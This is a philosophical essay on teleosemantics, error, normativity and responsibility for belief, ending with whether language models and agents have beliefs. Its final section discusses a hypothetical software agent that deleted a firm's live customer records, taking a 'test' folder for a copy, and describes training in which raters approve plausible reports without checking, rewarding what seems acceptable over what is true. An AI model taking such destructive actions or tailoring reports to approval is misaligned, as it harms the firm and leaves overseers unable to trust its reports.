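John Haugeland doubted that biology can provide a standard of correctness at all. Toribio quotes his main example, from a 1998 essay. A species of insect-eating bird evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and it developed a mechanism for detecting and avoiding the yellow ones. One day, a bird in good working order, in good light, rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly, and on another day it eats a rare poisonous orange one.

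Haugeland argued that we have no grounds for saying that the bird mistook either butterfly for something else. Its response can only mean whatever normally produces it in healthy birds, which is yellow butterflies. The bird avoided the yellow butterfly and not the orange one, so it detected what it was built to detect. If a bird's eyes are damaged, we can say that it has malfunctioned, but Haugeland thought that biology gives us no way to say that a healthy bird has got something wrong. Truth requires a distinction between malfunction and error, because people whose eyes and brains work perfectly still have false beliefs.

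Toribio agrees that any theory of content needs the distinction and thinks that teleosemantics can make it. The species has come to use yellow as a sign of poison, though not by exchanging reasons. The bird's behaviour depends on how its surroundings were in the past, and now they have misled it. She says we can tell that something has gone wrong because the behaviour has not helped the bird, which might starve in the first case and die of poison in the second. But nothing in the bird has broken. She compares this to the fall on the front steps and calls it mindless misrepresentation.

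Toribio's reply depends on which version of teleosemantics is true. It works well for the harmless yellow butterfly on Millikan's theory. The mechanism that makes the bird turn away has the function of protecting it from poison, so the signal means that the butterfly is poisonous, which is false in this case. But on Neander's theory, the signal means that the butterfly is yellow. The bird saw that correctly, so Haugeland is right that it made no mistake, although it would make one if a yellow lamp made an orange butterfly look yellow. The poisonous orange butterfly is a harder case for Toribio even on Millikan's theory, because the bird produced no signal that could be false, unless the absence of a signal counts as a message that the butterfly is safe.

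The harm to the bird also does not show that it made a mistake, because a correct belief can lead to starvation and, as the beavers show, a false one can be worth acting on. So Toribio needs another reason to say that the bird's state is about poison. Her case would be stronger if the birds could learn. If a young bird learned to avoid a certain wing pattern or smell after tasting a butterfly that carried it, and began to eat yellow ones that lacked it, its state would track poison by several routes, much as the dog's state tracks its owner. It would then be natural to say that the bird was wrong about the rare harmless butterfly. I think Haugeland's example shows that some simple detectors cannot make the mistakes we are tempted to attribute to them, but it does not show this of all animals.

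Toribio concludes that teleosemantics can explain error but not culpable error, which she defines as error the creature could reasonably have been expected to avoid. Nobody could have expected the bird to ask whether this yellow butterfly was an exception. She thinks Haugeland was right that these theories miss something but wrong about what it was. In her view, they miss the "strong normativity" of people who give and ask for reasons.

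### Whether a false belief is one that nobody ought to have

Her phrase suggests that there is also a weaker normativity in the bird's error. Some philosophers deny this. They think a state can be correct or incorrect without any implication about what anyone ought to do. Others think correctness or incorrectness always has such an implication.

The usual argument for an "ought" comes from Paul Boghossian (1989), who was writing about words. *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) calls it the simple argument. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word only to green things, so a speaker who means green by it ought to apply it only to green things. The same reasoning seems to work for beliefs. A belief that the shop is closed is correct only if the shop is closed, so one ought to have it only if the shop is closed. This would be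 a serious problem for teleosemantics, which derives correctness from facts about the past, because an "ought" does not follow from such facts alone.

It is hard to say exactly what the "ought" requires. We cannot be required to call every green thing green, since there are too many of them, just as there are too many truths for anyone to believe. Read strictly, the rule that a speaker ought to apply the word "green" only if the thing is green implies that she has no duty to call a red thing green, but does not forbid her to. Daniel Whiting has suggested replacing "ought" with "may", so that she may apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green.

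The main objection is that none of these follows. Dretske and several others made this objection around 2000, and *Against Content Normativity* (Glüer and Wikforss, 2009) developed it for beliefs. These philosophers accept that anything with content has conditions under which it is correct, but they call this fact "normatively innocent". Calling a belief incorrect classifies it as false rather than true. Saying that the believer has done something she ought not to have done is a further claim. If I tell a burglar that the green door leads to the safe when the red one does, I have deliberately said something false. But I have broken no rule about the meaning of "green", and my trick works only because the word has its usual meaning.

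Normativists such as Whiting and Allan Gibbard reply that "correct" is normative in its ordinary meaning. They also appeal to a distinction that Gideon Rosen drew. Playing certain notes makes a pianist's performance of the *Moonlight Sonata* correct, but to call it correct is also to say that a performance ought to have those notes. In the same way, truth may make a belief correct without being the whole of its correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this leaves room for a norm but gives us no reason to think that there is one. Dictionaries list both normative and non-normative uses of "correct", and we can say that a thermometer gives the correct temperature without thinking that it has obeyed a rule.

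Another kind of normativist thinks that rules come first and give our mental states their content. Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons and Haugeland's commitment to the standards of chess are both close to this view. Glüer and Wikforss respond with a dilemma. If a thinker follows a rule by having it in mind, she already has a state with content, which would need another rule to give it that content, and so on. If she can follow the rule without having it in mind, "following a rule" is just a label for what she does anyway. Glüer and Wikforss add that their arguments do not support naturalism, so the arguments help defend teleosemantics but are not evidence for it.

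One possible compromise draws on an argument Gibbard made in 2012, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes as the view that the concept of meaning is normative although the property of meaning is not. If the same is true of belief, a theory about selection might correctly describe what beliefs are, even though we bring in an "ought" whenever we talk about them.

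The critics seem to me to have the stronger argument, but the result matters less for accountability than one might expect. Suppose the normativists are right that we ought to believe only what is true. Then the woman on the steps ought not to have believed what she did, but she is still not at fault, because she had no way of knowing it was false. Culpability requires more than a false belief, whether or not correctness involves an "ought".

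If the critics are right, Toribio is also mistaken about what teleosemantic theories fail to explain. She says they cannot account for the relevant normativity of content. But the lazy student's error about Locke differs from the bird's error about the butterfly because of what we could have expected of the student, which is a fact about him, not about the content of his belief. Teleosemantic theories were not meant to explain this difference, since they usually explain how states come to have content, not how anyone grasps or understands it. Rejecting them for this reason would be as unfair as rejecting a theory of what words mean because it does not explain why lying is wrong.

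### The assessments that each account allows

Angelova-Elchinova (2024), in *Norms of Belief and Non-propositional Primal Beliefs*, argues that the familiar norms for belief, such as that it should be true or rational, all assume a believer who can reflect. She thinks that our most basic beliefs come from automatic processes of perception and emotion that we share with animals, so some of a cat's bad beliefs may be bad for the same reasons as human ones. She proposes judging these basic beliefs by both the proper function of the process that produces them and the environment it operates in.

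This would let us criticise a dog that ignored a strong scent, if its brain has the function of combining scents with sounds. But proper function is an imperfect guide to what the evidence supports. Beavers that readily believe they are in danger when the chance is one in ten would be functioning properly, even though the evidence is against danger every time. We could call the dive rational, since a needless dive does little harm, but it is harder to call the belief rational. Function therefore gives us a standard for how well a process works, and this standard agrees with the evidence only when selection has favoured weighing evidence well.

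| Account | Correctness | Rationality | Culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes or information alone | No, because nothing counts as an error | No | No |
| Dretske | Yes, most clearly for learned states | In part, if a creature can compare several signs of the same thing | No |
| Millikan | Yes, and the frog is wrong about the pellet | In part, as a process doing its job | No |
| Neander | Yes, but the frog is right about the pellet | In part, as a process doing its job | No |
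| Shea | Yes, with functions from learning or design as well as evolution | In part, as a process doing its job | No |
| Papineau | Yes, for goals as well as beliefs | In part, as beliefs and desires that work together | No |
| Burge | Yes, without relying on selection | In part, as perceiving as well as one can | No |
| Toribio | Yes, even for mindless beliefs | Yes, for believers who can weigh reasons | Yes, for mindful beliefs |

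### A function of self-correction

The culpability column might look different for a creature with a mechanism for correcting itself. Toribio's critical pop-out is a promising candidate for this mechanism, because teleosemantics is good at explaining automatic skills that come from training. A naturalist could then propose that a believer is at fault for an error if it has a mechanism whose function is to catch such errors and that mechanism failed.

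To explain why we blame the lazy student, the proposal needs to distinguish being unable to perform a function, as when a gland is too damaged to release its hormone, from being able to perform it and not doing so. So far it covers only two kinds of believer, and we blame neither. In the woman with dementia who fears her neighbour's dog, the mechanism is broken. In the woman on the steps, it works properly but nothing set it off. The student's ability to check his reading of Locke was intact and the confusing passage was in front of him, but he did not use the ability. A naturalist can therefore make sense of "he should have known better", because the function sets a standard that the student was able to meet and did not.

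But this would still blame too many things. Our cells have enzymes that correct mistakes in newly copied DNA, and nobody is at fault when they occasionally miss one that they could have caught. It would not help if the mechanism worked on representations instead, for instance by cancelling the frog's signal whenever two of its visual cues disagreed. Toribio's student could change his mind because he understood why he was wrong, and neither the enzymes nor the frog has that understanding.

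So the function would have to be responding to reasons, which brings back the problem of the bacteria. Suppose a student learns to withdraw a claim whenever the evidence is against it, and his teacher always frowns at such claims. His training has rewarded him equally for following the evidence and for avoiding frowns. We could find out which he learned by having the teacher frown at a well-supported claim. If he withdraws it, he learned to avoid frowns. Dretske and Neander would both look for such a difference, in what the student can learn from or is sensitive to, but the history of his rewards is not enough to find it.

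A function also reflects the aims of whatever shaped it. Imagine a woman who grew up in a sect that rewarded her for examining her thoughts and rooting out any doubt about its leader. She now corrects herself constantly, and when she suppresses a well-founded suspicion that he is a fraud, her self-correction is working as her training shaped it to, but it makes her beliefs worse. We might reasonably criticise her reasoning, but she may deserve less blame than someone who never examines his thoughts despite having had every chance to learn how. We cannot determine from her functions what chances she had.

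A naturalist can accept this and still claim that facts about function, ability and opportunity may make it fair to blame someone, even if those facts do not include the principle that blame should be fair. That principle belongs to ethics, and a theory of content should not be expected to provide it.

It is less clear that a function's history should matter to blame at all. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023), the overwhelming majority of teleosemanticists hold that functions depend on history. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of him that comes into being by accident. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, listen to objections and answer them. But he has no history of selection or learning, so on the standard theory his states have no functions or content, and he cannot be wrong about anything. Some defenders reply that intuitions about so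 fantastic a case are unreliable, and a few have adopted accounts of function that depend on what a part contributes now. Still, if Swampman insulted a guest and dismissed a good reason to apologise, most of us would be annoyed with him as we would with anyone else. We would be reacting to what he could understand and do at that moment, so learning where he came from probably wouldn't make him seem less rude.

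## The case that responsibility does not depend on reflection

If Swampman is at fault for dismissing a good reason to apologise, it is because he could understand the reason. It is less obvious that he must also be able to think about his own beliefs. Hilary Kornblith's book *On Reflection* (2012) is the best-known attack on the idea that such thinking has a special role in knowledge, reasoning or free will. If Kornblith is right, Toribio and Frankfurt both rely on a capacity that achieves much less than they suppose, though he does not offer a theory of blame himself.

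### The regress and the unreliability of reflection

One of Kornblith's targets is Laurence BonJour, who held that it is irresponsible to believe something without reflecting on it. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, quotes BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant like Maud but has no evidence for or against this power. He too comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because Norman never asked how he could know such a thing.

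Kornblith replies with a regress:

1. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it and judged it to be well supported.
2. That judgment is also a belief, and it can help only if it is justified too.
3. So the believer must have reflected on the judgment, and then on his judgment about the judgment, and so on without end.

Since nobody can do this, nobody would have any justified beliefs. In a review of the book, Tweedt (2015) explains that Kornblith uses the same argument against Frankfurt's second-order desires and Korsgaard's reflective standards. In each case, reflection is supposed to solve a problem that it also has, which is similar to Watson's earlier objection to Frankfurt.

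Kornblith's other argument is that reflection is often unreliable. He says in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection* that philosophers tend to presume unreflective beliefs guilty and reflective ones innocent. But reflection can protect a bad belief. A woman who wonders whether she is being unfair to her roommate about the bent plant may recall every cup he has broken and end up surer that he bent it.

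Toribio avoids the regress because, on her view, people need to reflect only when critical pop-out prompts them. But pop-out does not make the reflection that follows more reliable. The woman, for example, noticed at the right moment that her belief needed checking but checked it badly.

### How well people know their own reasons

Smithies describes one of the classic experiments behind Kornblith's pessimism. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people choosing between identical pairs of socks strongly favoured the ones on the right. The participants were unaware of doing so and tended to explain their choices by differences in colour or texture that did not exist.

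In a more surprising experiment from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of these trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman in the photograph originally chosen wore none.

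The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2010, several of them repeated the experiment with 180 shoppers, who tasted jams and smelled teas and noticed no more than about a third of the swaps.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, but not that people never know their reasons. A participant may have had a good reason for the first choice and missed the swap, though the researchers found little difference between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. Preferences between faces are also a poor guide to beliefs that rest on evidence. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty can usually point to some testimony, and others can check whether it supports a guilty verdict.

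Smithies adds that the sock choosers could have realized through careful reflection that they had no reason to prefer the socks on the right, even if they could not have discovered their bias that way. He also cites experiments in which reflection helped. In one from 1962, people who had to state a reason for each move did better at a puzzle that involved moving discs between pegs. Kornblith has since softened his view. According to *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now calls reflecting on one's beliefs "a mixed bag".

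Tweedt suspects that Kornblith's argument undermines itself, since a book about whether to trust reflection is itself a work of reflection. This objection seems hasty, because Kornblith can reply that his conclusions rest on experiments rather than introspection, and that he never claimed that all reflection fails.

The bigger limitation of Kornblith's argument is that even very unreliable reflection might be necessary for accountability. People are often bad at keeping promises, but only someone who can understand a promise can be at fault for breaking one. Kornblith has removed one reason for requiring reflection, namely that it makes beliefs more accurate. To show that accountability doesn't require reflection, one has to explain fault without it.

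### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly offers such an explanation in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using the hero of Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has helped Jim escape from slavery, but he grew up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. After thinking it over, he sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he finds he can't. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards feels that he has done wrong.

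Arpaly thinks Huck's lie deserves praise, although it would be a lapse, like a dieter's slice of cake, if a person's considered judgment determined where he stands. In their time together Huck has seen Jim hope, worry and grieve, and he has come to respond to him as a fellow human being, although he would never put it that way. He lies because of the facts that make lying right, and Arpaly does not think he must also believe that they make it right in order to deserve praise. He would not deserve that praise if he had lied only because he disliked the two men.

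Arpaly had earlier made a similar claim about rationality. Her example is Emily, a student who judges that she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry but feels more and more restless and unhappy. Emily has good reasons to leave, and she feels this way because of them, though she does not recognise this. She would act more rationally by leaving than by following her own judgment.

Blame works the same way on this account. A man who ignores someone's pain because he does not care about it is at fault, whether or not he has considered his own indifference. Arpaly can also explain why we don't blame dogs. She thinks a dog's mind cannot keep track of things like respect for persons, so its failure to act on them does not show ill will. This is a good alternative to the view that we don't blame dogs because they cannot examine their own desires.

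But Huck can reflect, though he does it badly because he has learned bad principles. His story shows that a person may deserve praise for acting against his reflective judgment, and it suggests that having thought about a bad principle does not excuse someone who follows it. Toribio can accept all of this because she requires only the capacity for reflection. Arpaly's case against her rests more on the explanation of why Huck deserves praise than on his example, and that explanation does not involve the capacity for reflection.

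### Attitudes as answers to questions

Pamela Hieronymi's account, which she applied to belief in *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), has the same feature. On this account, to believe that the shop is closed is to have settled the question of whether it is closed. The belief embodies the person's answer, so it makes sense to ask her for the reasons she takes to support it. If she changes her answer, she thereby changes her belief, without having to decide to alter a state of her mind as she might decide to move a chair.

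This explains how people can be responsible for beliefs they did not choose. It also suggests that managing beliefs from the outside, for instance by avoiding people who disagree, is a poor model for responsibility, since Hieronymi's believer answers for her view of the shop by talking about the shop itself.

In a 2005 article, Angela Smith applies a similar idea to failures of attention, discussing how she forgot a close friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget or consciously judge the day unimportant, yet an apology seemed in order. Smith's explanation is that what we notice and remember normally depends on what we judge important. If so, the husband in Toribio's example, who never sees that his wife is exhausted, may be open to criticism even if he did not first neglect to train himself.

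Forgetting something does not always show that a person doesn't care about it. A man who has not slept for three days may forget the birthday of someone he loves. Smith's account therefore works best for repeated lapses, or for a single lapse that nothing else explains.

Both philosophers still have to explain why we cannot ask a dog to justify its belief that its owner was at the door. The dog's belief responds to evidence, so in some sense the dog has answered a question. The most natural reply is that the dog can't understand a request for reasons. On this view, a believer can be answerable for its beliefs without having examined them, but it needs some ability to recognise one thing as a reason for another.

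One could instead settle for a weaker kind of accountability. Buckley describes Diligent Doug, who lives in a community whose leaders have shut out the evidence that humans are changing the climate. Doug researches the subject carefully in the local library and concludes that humans aren't changing the climate. Buckley thinks that others should not blame him, but may hold him responsible by trusting him less on this subject. But we would also trust a thermometer less after finding that it hangs in the sun. Trusting Doug less looks like accountability only if we also expect him to reconsider when he sees the evidence his library left out.

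### Reasons-responsiveness

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the most detailed account of responsibility in terms of responding to reasons. On their account, responsibility depends on how the process that led to an action would respond in other circumstances. The process must be receptive, meaning it can recognise reasons to do otherwise, and reactive, meaning it can produce a different action because of such a reason.

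Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). A man who steals a colleague's lunch from the office fridge is regularly receptive only if he recognises an intelligible pattern of reasons against taking it, some of them moral. If he would see a reason to stop on learning that his colleague was poor, he should also see one on learning that she was poor and diabetic. He would lack such a pattern if he saw a reason to stop only when his colleague had a particular name. For reactivity, it is enough that in at least one possible case the same process would lead him to leave the lunch alone because of a sufficient reason to do so.

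The difference allows for weakness of will. People who see that they should not do something and do it anyway are often to blame, so an account that held people responsible only if they always acted on the reasons they saw would excuse too many of them. Animals and small children are exempt because they are not receptive to moral reasons. None of this requires the thief to think about his desire for the sandwich.

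Alfred Mele objected that being able to react to one reason is not enough for responsibility. He imagined a man whose fear of going outside keeps him from his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house caught fire. The man understands why he should attend and can react to at least one reason for going out, yet it seems harsh to blame him. Fischer and Ravizza could require more reactivity, but they would then have to say how much, and any answer may excuse some people who merely give in to temptation.

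Another of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions does require some reflection. The process must be the agent's own, and he makes it his own by coming to see himself as someone whose choices affect the world and who is a fair target for praise and blame. Most people acquire this view in childhood and seldom think about it again, but it is still a view about oneself. Fischer and Ravizza include the condition partly to handle cases like that of the man whose hypnotist gave him a new craving, since he has not taken responsibility for the process that now moves him. Anyone who wants to do without reflection altogether must drop this condition and find another way to handle his case.

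Conor McHugh and others have extended the account to belief. A believer is receptive if she can recognise evidence against what she believes, and reactive if she can change her mind because of it. Receptivity and reactivity are harder to separate in belief than in action. A smoker may see that she has every reason not to smoke and still light a cigarette, but it is much harder to imagine someone who fully appreciates that the evidence shows a shop is open and still believes it is closed.

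So the faults we find with beliefs will mostly be failures of receptivity. The parent who still believes his guilty son is innocent does not see how strong the evidence is. But he would see it if the defendant were somebody else's son, so he can assess this kind of evidence. That seems a good reason to find fault with his belief, whether or not he has asked himself why he holds it. It may still matter that he could understand someone who told him that love had biased him.

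### The chimpanzees and the stone

If creatures can be rational without reflecting, we would expect some to weigh evidence well without having any thoughts about their beliefs. A 2025 study in *Science* by Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested how well chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda weigh evidence. In each experiment, the researchers hid food in one of several containers, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose, then gave it another clue and let it choose again.

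*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, describes four such experiments in more detail, including what appears to be the most demanding test in the *Science* study. The first two experiments gave 15 chimpanzees a strong clue and a weaker one, in varying order. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*, rational choices in the *Science* study were two or three times as common as other choices.

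In the demanding test, 22 chimpanzees received information that undermined the first clue without pointing to the other container. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a container after hearing something rattle inside. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the other version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was clear. The chimpanzees switched containers significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect did not differ detectably between sound and sight.

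Engelmann says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that this behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Schleihauf likewise told ScienceAlert that the test is evidence that chimpanzees are aware of why they believe things. On their reading, the animal that saw the stone realised that its reason for choosing the container was no longer good.

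There is a simpler reading, on which the chimpanzee thinks only about the containers. Suppose there are two, that food is equally likely to be in either, and that the first also has a one in ten chance of containing a stone. It rattles if it contains food, a stone or both. The probability of a rattle is then

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55,

and the probability that a rattling container has food in it is 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91 per cent. If a stone turns out to be inside, the stone is enough to explain the noise, and the probability of food falls back to 50 per cent. A leaf explains nothing, so the figure stays at 91. A creature that tracked these probabilities would switch more often after a stone than after a leaf, just as the chimpanzees did. It would have thoughts about food, stones and noises, but none about its own beliefs or reasons.

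An even simpler explanation is that the animals avoid a container that has just produced a stone because a stone is less appetising than a leaf. This is unlikely, because in the version with the screens the chimpanzees turned away from something that looked like an apple. That version does not rule out the calculation about hidden causes, since a picture explains the sight of an apple just as a stone explains a rattle.

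Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, suggest a position between these readings. Writing mainly about children, they argue that responding to some kinds of undermining evidence does not require reflection, and that the ability to assess reasons reflectively later grows out of this simpler ability. If they are right, the test identifies an important step towards reflection, but a chimpanzee could take that step without having the concept of a reason.

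In a further experiment, 22 chimpanzees faced a competitor that made the opposite choice. They could see whether the competitor had seen evidence, even when they could not see that evidence themselves. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had evidence and they had none than in the reverse case. The statistical support is much weaker here (p = .043), so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

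On either reading, the study counts against a simple link between reflection and accountability. If the chimpanzees were thinking only about containers, they weighed conflicting and undermined evidence without reflecting, so rationality does not require reflection. If they were reflecting, reflection is not enough for accountability, because nobody would blame a chimpanzee for sticking with the container that held the stone. Schleihauf herself thinks humans are special because they give reasons and ask others for them.

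### A feeling in place of a thought

Nicholas Shea has proposed something between reflecting and merely responding to evidence. His *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* discusses an example from Paul Boghossian. A highly strung man thinks that he is having a lot of fun, and immediately finds himself thinking that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the second does not seem to him to follow from it. In an ordinary inference, the conclusion does seem to follow.

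Boghossian holds that a person who infers something takes the premises to support the conclusion. If taking means having a further belief, this may lead to a regress, and it may also imply that young children never infer anything. Kornblith explains good inference by flexible use of information, which avoids both problems but leaves out how the inference seems to the thinker. Shea suggests that what is missing is a feeling of reliability that accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. He compares it to feelings of certainty and uncertainty about what one sees or remembers, which can make a person stop and look again.

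Such a feeling concerns the person's own thinking, but having it does not require concepts such as belief or evidence. Psychologists have found signals of this kind in infants and several other animals. Most of the research Shea draws on is about perception, memory and action, so his claim about inference is still a hypothesis. If it is true, it would help explain how a person can tell that a belief needs rechecking. But since animals have similar feelings and we don't hold them to account, accountability must require more than the feeling.

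Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, asks for more than a feeling. He says that before making a judgment, a competent believer assesses the risk of being wrong, though she may do so unconsciously. That risk depends on her skill, her current state and her situation. Someone who declines to name a distant bird may have registered that she is tired and the light is poor without consciously considering either. For Sosa, a belief backed in this way is reflective knowledge, which is better than animal knowledge. Smithies reports Kornblith's complaint that one could equally well distinguish knowledge acquired on weekdays from knowledge acquired at weekends. That is unfair to Sosa when someone's competence is in doubt, because then it clearly matters whether she has assessed it, but it is harder to see what the assessment adds in other cases.

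### Challenges from other people

The philosopher Michael Williams holds that people are entitled to many of their beliefs by default. They have to defend a belief only when somebody raises a relevant challenge, and the challenger needs a reason too. For example, a shopkeeper is entitled to believe that her shop is closed without having checked. If an employee says that he has just seen the lights on, she must explain this or give up the belief. If he only asks how she knows that she is not dreaming, she doesn't have to answer until he gives her some reason to think she might be.

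This stops the regress, because a belief can go unexamined as long as nothing counts against it. It also accommodates the man who never questions anything unprompted but listens when others do. Kornblith objects that if justification depends on answering challenges, it depends on what the challengers accept. In a community that settles disputes by asking a soothsayer, an answer that satisfied the soothsayer would justify even an absurd belief. This is a serious objection to such views as accounts of what makes a belief well supported. It is less damaging to them as accounts of whether someone can answer for a belief, because we can judge that by her ability to respond to good challenges, even if her community raises mostly bad ones.

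Other people may also make reflection work better. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, argues that Kornblith's evidence mostly concerns people reflecting alone, and so does not show that reflection in general is unreliable. In a 1998 experiment, David Moshman and Molly Geil asked students which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of those who worked alone solved the puzzle, compared with three-quarters of the small groups. Ambardekar does not claim that reflecting with others is always reliable, and people in a group who already agree can make each other's reasoning worse.

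Ambardekar also takes reflection to include more than thinking about one's own mind. A juror who asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict is reflecting on reasons, even if she never considers her own beliefs. Choice blindness is much less of a threat to this view, because the juror can assess the evidence without knowing what first persuaded her. The broader definition also helps Toribio with the case of the woman who looked for soil, provided she asked whether a bent stalk was good evidence against her roommate.

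Careful thinking alone would not be enough. Melis and Blakey give the example of a runner who overtakes the person in second place. Many people first say that she is now in first place, then realise she is in second. They can correct themselves by thinking about the runners, without considering what supports what. The woman with the plant may have thought about wind and soil in the same way.

### Whether the capacity can be dropped

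Most of these proposals weaken the demand for reflection. Williams requires people to answer when challenged instead of constantly examining themselves, and Ambardekar allows them to reflect on evidence and to do it together. Shea's feeling of reliability requires no reflection, but he offers it as part of an account of inference and does not say it makes anyone accountable. Arpaly comes closest to dropping the demand.

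On Smithies' view, responsibility requires the ability to reflect, but justification does not. He thinks a dog's belief is justified if an ideally rational counterpart with the same evidence would keep it after reflecting, even though the dog itself can't reflect. Kornblith answers that reflection then plays no part in making beliefs justified, because on that view beliefs could be justified by their own features in a world where no creature had ever reflected.

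Smithies argues that responsibility is different because to blame someone is to demand something of them. There is no point in making a demand of someone who cannot understand it or use it to regulate their beliefs and actions. He calls this ability a capacity for reflection and concludes that responsibility requires it. This is the best objection to the view that responsibility does not depend on reflection. But an agent can understand a demand without thinking about its own beliefs, at least when the demand concerns somebody else.

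Suppose an injury has left a man unable to think about his own thoughts, though he still understands other people and the world. He takes the last painkillers in the house for a mild headache while his sister lies in agony in the next room. He can see that she is suffering and needs the pills more. If he takes them because he does not care, it seems right to resent what he does. He could understand someone who said, "She was in pain and you took her pills," and he could even be sorry for what he had done to her.

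Suppose he also accuses his sister of breaking a cup because he found it in pieces near her door. If someone shows him that the cat knocked it over, he will drop the accusation. We could fairly criticise him for not looking at the paw prints, since he knows what they mean. But he couldn't understand the complaint that he had been too quick to believe the worst of her, because that complaint is about how he formed his belief. He could learn to look for paw prints next time, and perhaps for other traces after other accidents. It would be unfair to blame him for not seeing what these mistakes had in common.

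## Whether current AI systems have beliefs and goals

The injured man who took the painkillers had beliefs about his sister and wanted to be rid of his headache, so others could criticise what he believed and wanted even though he could not think about his own mind. It is less clear that a language model, or a software agent that runs on one, believes or wants anything. If software agents have no beliefs, the one that deleted the firm's customer records was not mistaken about the folder.

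### From text to tools

A language model uses a very large network of adjustable numbers to compute how probable each possible next token is. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question. The developers train a second model to predict these rankings and adjust the first until its answers score well. Many also give the model tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass certain tests, and adjust it to make successful outputs more probable. To make an agent, they connect the model to other software. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools and writes a command. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model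 continues from there until the job is finished.

### One state with three histories

If training counts as a kind of selection, teleosemantics implies that a state's content depends on which part of the training shaped it. Suppose the database agent's model has an internal state that occurs when it reads a folder name containing "test". The state makes the model likely to write that the folder holds a test copy and to go ahead with deleting the folder.

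Suppose only text prediction shaped this state. Manuals and forum posts that mention such a folder usually go on to call it a copy, and the state survived training because it helped predict those words. On Millikan's approach, the state would then mean something like "the writer is about to call this a copy". It would be correct even if the writer mistakenly called live data a copy, and false if the writer went on to say that the data was live.

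Now suppose that human ratings shaped the state. The model works through 100 practice jobs, 90 with folders that are copies and 10 with live folders. The raters read the agent's reports without looking at the disk and approve all 100 because every report sounds sensible. The state led to approval whether or not the folder was a copy, so nothing in this history supports reading its content as "this is a copy" rather than "people would accept that this is a copy". On the second reading, the state was correct when the agent deleted the firm's records, since the employee would also have accepted that the folder was a copy.

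With a checked task, a program inspects the customer records after each job, rewarding the 90 harmless deletions and penalising the other 10. The state now survives because folders with such names usually are copies. It therefore means that the folder is a copy, which was false in the firm's case. If the program instead measured only free space, it would reward all 100 deletions, and the state might mean only that deleting the folder will free some space.

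On Neander's theory, by contrast, if the state responds only to a word in the folder's name, the state means that the name contains that word, whichever kind of training shaped it. The agent therefore read the name correctly. To be wrong about the database, it would need a state that also responded to other signs, such as recent changes to the files. Models usually go through more than one kind of training, so many of their states may have mixed or indefinite content.

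Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, also distinguish between models by their training. They grant that a model's states represent things and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. A model trained only to predict text may develop an accurate picture of the world, but the picture's function is to help with prediction, and a simpler, false one might do that better. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs. They think further training can give its states the function of being true, as long as it rewards truthful answers. They admit that raters can reward only what seems true to them, and the ten live folders show how much difference this can make.

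### Whether text can connect a model to the world

This assumes that a model's states can be about folders. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a doubt about this in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more words, never to the things the words stand for. A model that has only processed text seems to be in the same position.

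Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some models' vectors, the lists of numbers they compute with, represent things in the world. Linking a word to other words, pictures or database entries isn't enough by itself, because these are representations too. In their view, a model's state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and training favoured the state for carrying it.

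The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. The text that models learn from also comes from people who deal with the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in this chain of testimony. They cite a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 some colour words paired with the three numbers that computers use to display each colour. GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for other colour words. So it had picked up something about how colours relate to one another, although it had never processed an image.

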